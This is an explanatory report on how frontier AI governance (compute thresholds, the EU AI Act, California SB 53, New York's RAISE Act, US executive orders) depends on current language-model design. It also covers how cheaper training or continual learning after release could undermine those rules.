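# How AI Governance Depends on the Design of Today's Language Models

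## How frontier AI models are built and regulated today

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, government programmes and company policies that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it is less than five years old. The people who wrote it had large language models in mind, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company trains such a model in a data centre, stops changing it, tests it, and then runs it for customers over the internet. A rule that works well for these models could fail to cover a system that is built or run differently.

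"Severe harm" has a fairly specific meaning here. For example, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's new RAISE Act concerns the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

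### From training to release

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the function computes. The largest published models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens, much of it text from the public internet, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions on that batch slightly better. This gives the model broad general knowledge, but it is still awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into a usable product. The developer trains it further on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens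 whatever behaviour earns a high score. Much of a model's skill at programming or mathematics comes from this phase, as does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Since late 2024, the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has made post-training increasingly critical and resource-intensive, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Older accounts are now dated on this point. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes post-training as using far less computing power than pre-training.

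During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. At some point the developer picks one, stops updating it, and gives it to testers, who measure its ordinary quality and look for dangerous abilities. If the results are acceptable, or the developer can make them acceptable by adding safeguards, the developer releases the model to users.

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. A chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation is usually relying on stored notes that the surrounding software adds to its input. Developers keep the weights fixed for technical as well as commercial reasons. When they keep training a network on new tasks, it tends to get worse at the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Goemans and colleagues give this as the reason current language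 models are largely static. Companies improve their products by training a new version and going through the sequence again.

A developer can release a model by hosting it or by publishing its weights. Most of the strongest models are hosted, so their weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests to those machines. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies.

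### Counting the operations

The standard measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

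For transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, a simple estimate works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here means the weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

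Meta published the figures needed to estimate how much computation it used to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a leading AI chip of that generation managed in practice, would need about 3,000 years, and 16,000 of them would need about ten weeks. Training runs of this size therefore happen in large data centres, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing them.

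For a "mixture of experts" model, the estimate counts only the weights each token uses, because each token passes through only part of the network. The formula as applied here covers only pre-training. There is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The usual practice is to count the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and post-training. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The two methods gave nearly the same number when post-training used little compute, but they can now differ noticeably.

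Inference doesn't update weights, so it needs only the first two of the six operations, which for Llama 3.1 405B come to about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, or two seconds of work for the chip above. That is tiny compared with the training run, but popular models give a great many answers. After the model has processed about 47 trillion tokens in use, three times the number it was trained on, inference would have used as much compute as pre-training did.

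### Five policy tools

A compute threshold is a number of training operations, set in law, above which a developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model or reporting on it. Thresholds are attractive because more training compute has generally meant a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations and New York's is 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between them.

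Capability evaluations test the model directly. Before release, testers try to find out how dangerous its capabilities are, for example whether it can discover and exploit software flaws or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The testers may work for the developer, an independent evaluator or a government institute. Their results help the developer decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to delay its release.

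Statutes address access through a provider less often, but much everyday safety work depends on it. When a model runs only on machines its provider controls, every request passes through the provider's software. The provider can therefore check who a customer is, filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer.

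Export controls apply to hardware. Frontier training runs use thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or manufacture the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the purpose as keeping the chips needed for massive training runs away from US adversaries, particularly China.

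Developers also try to protect a model's weights, which training produces and which are stored in a set of files. At two bytes per weight, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A thief who copies the files gets the model's capabilities without paying for the training, and can also remove its safeguards. Developers therefore limit which employees and programs can access the files, and try to make large transfers difficult.

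### Who uses them

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive law on AI. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Caputo explains that providers of models "with systemic risk", the law's term for frontier general-purpose models, must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also secure the models against theft and attack. A code of practice adds detail to these duties, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. The code includes monitoring after release, which Goemans and colleagues present as a newer norm in a field that has mostly concentrated on the period before release.

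In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but its successor, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. This is partly meant to produce evidence for better laws later. According to the report, Senate Bill 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

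New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. All developers of models above the threshold must publish transparency reports and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums compared with the revenue of the companies involved.

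Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further in one respect, requiring a yearly audit of a developer's safety practices by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it applies from 2027. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described the audit requirement while the bill was awaiting signature.

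Apart from the chip controls, federal oversight of frontier models is mostly voluntary, and much of it is secret. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, but President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the current order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence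 for new models.

Outsiders know little about how the government's voluntary testing of AI models works in practice. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

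At the end of September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Congress could pass a firmer law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, so the rules in California, New York and Illinois may not last.

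AI companies also set their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the company to test for them before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company promises stronger safeguards, usually tighter security for the model's weights and stricter controls on its use. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in California and New York now require the largest developers to publish one. The companies still write most of the content.

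### The shared assumption

These arrangements differ considerably in how binding they are, but nearly all rest on the same three assumptions about AI systems. The first is that capability comes from training, so counting operations or chips gives a rough idea of who is building something dangerous. The second is that capability is fixed at release, so the results of testing one checkpoint apply to millions of later conversations. The third is that a few firms hold this capability, so a regulator has a short list of companies to watch and a provider can cut off a customer who misuses the model.

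Two papers state versions of this claim. Caputo writes that frontier regulation relies on a "pretraining paradigm". Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "model-level governance". The two ideas differ slightly in scope. Caputo counts the chip controls among the rules that depend on the paradigm, while Goemans and colleagues put them, along with whistleblower protections, outside model-level governance.

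Some AI rules depend more than others on how today's models are built. The federal order uses a capability test where the state laws use a compute threshold, so it could in principle cover a model trained with little compute. New York's 72-hour duty to report disasters applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the law would not cover a disaster involving a model trained with less.

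## What a different kind of AI system would change

Two changes in AI development would undermine these assumptions. Training a highly capable model could require far less computing power, or models could keep learning after release. Either change could happen without the other, though people often conflate them. A developer might discover a training method that needs a thousandth of the computing power used today, then freeze the model, test it and sell access to it as companies do now. Another might spend as much on training as anyone, then let the model's weights keep changing as people use it.

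Efficient learning is easy to confuse with continual learning because the human brain, the best-known efficient learner, also never stops learning. But the two affect policy differently. Cheap training makes capable developers more numerous and harder to find. When a system keeps learning after release, old test results become less informative, even if everybody knows who developed it.

### Gradual gains in efficiency

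Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers use better algorithms or better data to reach the same capability with less training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

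Putting a yearly rate on this is harder. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predicted two standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute required for a given score halved about every eight months (90% confidence interval: 2 to 22 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

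Newer models are difficult to compare with old ones because they soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks statistically and placing 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship between capability and training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

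Here k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln(training compute), and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. That increase lets a developer reach the same capability with ln(training compute) lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute required fell about sixfold a year.

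That figure depends heavily on twelve Meta models. Using only Llama 2 gives a rate of fourfold and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, because with a smaller k, less of the progress is attributed to compute and more to algorithms. The full range across the three families is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to check.

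Some estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. It picks a level of capability, finds the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and measures how fast that minimum fell. Depending on the level chosen, the result ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, so the headline numbers are very rough. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

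MIRI was measuring how quickly followers catch up, and catching up is easier than reaching a capability first. Followers know the capability is possible, and they can use distillation, which means training their own model on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Catch-up figures also make recent reasoning models look more efficient than they are, because these models replace some training compute with more inference compute on each answer.

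The estimates at the low end come from people who have tried to identify the specific improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran small experiments on the main innovations between 2012 and 2023, a period for which earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10.

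Much of the remainder seems to come from improvements that help more in larger runs. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Epoch AI explains that in the experiments, the efficiency gain over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, but the largest experiments used only about 10^18, so this is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests that, if the extrapolation is roughly right, some of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas comes from applying a few old ones at larger scale.

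Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reaches a similar conclusion. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, have raised efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. One of his checks is nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. One reply to the first version of the essay was that he should also count reinforcement learning, since it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it.

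Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, and no available dataset is good enough to settle the rest.

Even at the lower rates, the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly. If it falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^23 in just under four years. At threefold a year, it would take a little over six. But the leading companies can use the same methods in their own larger runs, so they needn't lose their lead. Distillation gives followers a version of what a leader has already built, and improvements that work best at scale favour whoever has the most chips. Gradual progress therefore spreads older capabilities more reliably than the newest ones. It can also reduce the compute needed to train frontier models. Anthropic trained most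 of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

A government might respond by trying to slow the spread of better algorithms. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats the experiments as moderate evidence that this wouldn't work without limits on compute too. Developers could get further gains from their existing algorithms just by training larger models.

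### The argument for a sudden break

In a sudden break, even the newest capabilities would become cheap. Byrnes made the best-developed case for this in 2025. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for the most ambitious tasks, and that someone will eventually find a much more powerful and efficient one that works more like the brain.

People can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of mind. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever be able to do this without human help, whatever tools or extra training they get, because he thinks their ability comes almost entirely from imitating human text. That would limit them to roughly what humans already know.

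Reinforcement learning weakens this premise, because it can improve a model on any problem where software can check the answer, even if no human has written the answer down. Even if the premise is true, a much cheaper way to get the capabilities that language models already have would be enough to cause the governance problem.

The next premise is that a better algorithm exists, and the evidence is the human cortex. Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units that starts out knowing very little. People with the same brain that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Critics answer that the cortex may be doing roughly what a transformer does, building a predictive model of the world. In that case, what language models lack lies elsewhere in the brain, and developers could perhaps add it to them without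 starting again.

Byrnes also thinks the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, and they have to specify the whole body as well as the brain's learning rules. One objection is that even a short algorithm can contain many details that matter. Another is that, given the money at stake, someone would already have found a far better method if one were within reach. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare, but gives the example of wheeled suitcases, which people took a surprisingly long time to invent.

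Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, that roughly match its performance. This could mean the field is close to a real limit, or that all these designs share the same limitation, since developers train them in much the same way on much the same data.

The premise that matters most for governance is that a brain-like system would need little compute. Byrnes guesses that one with human-level ability could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take about a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in that year, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He bases it on his view of what computations the brain performs, a question on which neuroscientists disagree.

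Memory is a problem for the single graphics card. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. That would fill 1,250 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how many synapses a working copy of the algorithm would need. The training figure is more plausible than it sounds. One rough estimate puts the brain's computation over a human lifetime at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost around $200,000 to buy in 2025. If there is a way to learn as efficiently as people do, many organisations can already afford the computation.

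The transformer is the best precedent for a design change that greatly improves efficiency, but it helped large developers most because its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Byrnes has in mind a change that would help small developers most. He also expects a brain-like system not to rely on training data for its abilities, so its developers wouldn't need a large collection of text or a stronger model's outputs.

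Byrnes is pessimistic about governing such a system. He expects that once the method became known, tens of thousands of people and groups would be able to train one, so knowing where the big data centres are and what runs in them would help governments only a little. The research stage before that would be no easier to regulate, because it would consist of researchers publishing papers about small experimental models that don't seem dangerous. He adds that opposition to large language models might even benefit these researchers, who can present their work as the safer alternative. Some readers who also expect a more efficient method argued that limits on compute would give companies a stronger reason to look for one.

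None of this shows that a break will happen. But estimates of gradual progress can't rule it out, because they measure improvement within a family of methods and provide very little evidence about methods nobody has found. A reduction smaller than the full thousandfold could also cause trouble, since a method several times less efficient than Byrnes imagines would still put frontier training within reach of many university departments.

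### Learning after release

*Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* points out that training and deployment, usually thought of as two separate stages, are each a set of properties. During training, the weights change, mistakes do little harm, and the model is often shut off from the outside world. After deployment, the weights stay fixed, mistakes can hurt people, and the inputs may change in ways the developer didn't expect. These properties don't have to go together. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, used the live web while still in training, and a developer can keep updating a model that customers already rely on.

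"Continual learning" covers several ways a system can change after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four levels by what changes and how long the change lasts.

- A frozen system treats every request separately. The same input gives the same spread of possible answers to every user on every day.
- An in-context learner uses what has already happened in the current session. If a user corrects it, it can apply the correction for the rest of the conversation, but the information disappears when the session ends.
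- A storage-based learner writes information to an external store and reads it back later. The store might hold notes about a user, a library of documents or instructions that an agent has written for itself. The weights still don't change.
- A parameter-based learner changes its own weights, or other parts of its design, in response to experience.

A system's output depends on its input and its internal state, which includes the conversation so far, any stored memories and the weights. A frozen system keeps the same internal state forever. In a learning system, each exchange can change that state, so two copies that start out identical will diverge if people use them differently. A test of the released copy therefore may not describe a copy that has been in use for a year.

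Almost every chatbot now learns in context, and many products also store information for later use, such as ChatGPT with its memory feature and coding agents that keep files of notes about a project. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify learning through changes to the weights of general-purpose models as still under research. Their definition requires the learning to be automatic and continuous, so it excludes a developer's new version and a customer's one-off fine-tuning.

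Continuous learning is getting harder to distinguish from the release of new versions. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions and released new weights several times a day. Users would have trouble telling this from a model that learns continuously. The developer still makes each update and can inspect it before release, but such frequent releases leave little time for thorough testing.

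The main technical obstacle to changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting. The weights that a training step adjusts also hold the model's older skills. If the new examples don't involve those skills, the adjustment can damage them without affecting the training score. In pre-training, developers avoid much of this by shuffling the data so that each batch contains a mixture. After release, experience arrives in whatever order it happens, so a customer-service model might see only questions about refunds for a week.

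Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, penalising changes to weights that matter for older tasks, or keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. In November 2025, Google researchers proposed "nested learning", in which parts of a network update at different speeds, so that some can be updated with recent events while others retain older knowledge. They built an experimental model, Hope, to test the idea.

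Narrower systems are further along in continual learning. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of data from Bosch, where models that predict maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations as they entered production. Factories like these often produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a commercial feature that helps MVTec's machine-vision software adapt to changes on a production line. These systems do one job, so their owners can easily tell when performance drops. It's much harder to notice when a general-purpose model has lost a skill or a safety behavior.

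### Three imagined systems

Three hypothetical AI systems help separate the effects of these changes. Each has features chosen to test a different part of current policy.

The efficient system is as capable as the best models of its day, but its developer used only about 10^23 FLOP to train it. That is a hundredth of the European Union's compute threshold, a thousandth of New York's, and about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The system's weights stay frozen after training.

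An H100-class chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^14 per second, or about 10^21 in a 30-day month, so the developer would need about 100 chips for a month to reach 10^23 FLOP. As a check, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million H100-hours. Scaling that down from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^23 gives about 81,000 hours, or roughly 110 chips for a month. If chips rented for $2 an hour, the final run would cost between $140,000 and $165,000. The research that led up to it could cost far more.

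The shared learner is a single model that a company hosts in its own data centres. The company trained it in the usual way with more than 10^26 FLOP, but every night an automatic process updates the weights using that day's conversations. All customers get the same new version in the morning. The nightly updates can use little compute compared with the original training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, learning from 10 billion tokens a day would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP daily, and a year of updates would use less than a quarter of the compute that went into Llama's original training.

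The local learner also starts out as one expensive, conventionally trained model. Its developer then distributes copies to hospitals, companies, governments and individuals, who run them on their own hardware. Each copy updates its own weights from its owner's use, and the copies don't share what they learn. After a year, 10,000 owners have 10,000 different models, and the developer may have no record of any of them. The owners would need good hardware, since training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and several times as much memory if all the weights can change. Training only a small set of additional weights would take much less memory.

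| | Efficient system | Shared learner | Local learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | About 10^23 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Weights after release | Frozen | Change every day | Change separately in each copy |
| Where it runs | Anywhere its developer chooses | The developer's data centres | The owners' hardware |
| Who controls the capability | Potentially thousands of developers | One company | Every owner of a copy |

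Real systems could combine these features. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be as cheap to train as the efficient system and would keep learning as the local learner does, so it would make nearly every current rule harder to apply.

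## Training compute as a measure of risk

Compute thresholds measure one step in making a model and infer the rest from it, so they are very exposed to changes in how developers build AI. The case for them has four premises:

- Capability follows training compute, so models that took more operations to train are more likely to be dangerous.
- A developer can count the operations at a definite moment, before the model can harm anyone.
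- Only a few well-funded companies train models above the line, so the rules spare everyone else.
- The total is a plain number that developers and regulators will rarely dispute.

Only the claim about capability is about danger; the others are about administration, and they explain why legislators chose such an indirect measure. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen measures danger much more directly, but nobody can run the test until the model exists, and experts may disagree about the result. With a compute threshold, a company can tell from its training plans whether a law will apply.

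### Thresholds in force and proposed

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model", so a model trained with that many or fewer doesn't qualify, whatever it can do. New York uses the same figure.

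President Biden's revoked executive order also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it used a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently thought that the same amount of compute could be far more dangerous with some kinds of data than with others.

Anthropic wants a federal law with a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected on November 30, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Sacks argued that it would therefore cover developers of much less capable systems. Large companies can afford compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rule could favour established companies.

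At the same chip speed and rental price as for the efficient system, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Very few independent developers could afford that, though a well-funded start-up might. Which developers a threshold would affect also depends on the law's other conditions. California puts its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a similar test in a federal law would exempt most of the firms Sacks is worried about. His figure of 10^27 for leading models also looks doubtful, given what Anthropic disclosed four days later.

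### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic stated on December 4 that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less. A forum comment by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the totals include post-training. Anthropic therefore didn't get below 10^26 FLOP by leaving out reinforcement learning.

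Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have contributed more than extra compute to recent growth in capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research.

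Compute still matters. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement, which says only "most", is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. With a given set of methods, a larger run also tends to produce a better model. The premise fails when a legislature turns that tendency into a fixed compute threshold, because methods improve every year and differ between companies.

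The disclosure also weakens the claim that the number is hard to dispute. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several of them are probably below 10^26. People who study these models closely can't tell whether the models are above or below 10^26, and a regulator without access to company records would have the same trouble.

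A model's compute total also depends on the numerical precision used in training. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and California's law counts both the same. Two companies could therefore keep the same chips busy for the same time and end up with totals that differ by a factor of two.

### What California's law covers

Whether Senate Bill 53 still covers Anthropic depends on how the statute defines both a kind of model and a kind of developer. Its text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous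 calendar year.

Most duties require both the right developer and the right model.

| Duty | Who has it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Frontier developers | Frontier models |
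| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |

If Anthropic has ever trained a model above the compute threshold, it remains a frontier developer even if its later models use less compute, because the law's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no time limit. But the duties in the table don't apply to a model it trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, even if that model is more capable than the one above it. Anthropic could release the smaller-compute model without a transparency report. If that model then contributed to a disaster, the law would encourage Anthropic to report this but wouldn't require it.

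Two features of the law narrow the gap. First, a small model may have been trained from a larger one that the company keeps for internal use, and the duties on internal use apply to the larger model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. Second, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company whose framework covers all its models has arguably bound itself to follow it for all of them.

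Neither feature applies to a company that has never crossed the compute threshold. The developer of the efficient system, which took 10^23 FLOP to train, would have none of these duties even if it earned billions of dollars a year.

California's legislators state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in the law's opening findings. They also accept that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

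The best defence of compute thresholds is that they were only meant to be a first filter. Epoch AI makes this case in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. A regulator can use compute to pick the models that deserve scrutiny, then test them to find out how dangerous they are. Auditors can check the total compute after training, and Epoch AI and its collaborators expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing where companies use the most compute.

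False alarms are tolerable in a filter like this, because they only lead a developer to do some unnecessary testing. Misses are worse, since nobody has to test a model that the filter lets through. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that a filter at 10^26 now misses frontier models. It doesn't give compute totals for individual models, so it doesn't show how many a filter at 10^25 would miss.

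### Compute that the total leaves out

Choosing a better number wouldn't solve every problem. Epoch AI raises three objections to training totals themselves.

One problem with using training compute to measure risk is that operations differ in how much capability they add. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so counting all operations equally made little difference. Reasoning training has changed that. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train it. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero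 went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Many totals also leave out compute used for other purposes, such as training the teacher model for distillation. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating such text took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute. Biden's order, unlike the EU's law, did not count compute used to generate synthetic data. Current totals also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A regulator could add all of these to the definition, but nobody knows how much each contributes to capability, or how they interact.

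The remaining objection is that training compute doesn't measure capabilities a model gains after training. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming, without additional training, by giving it access to files, software tools and databases.

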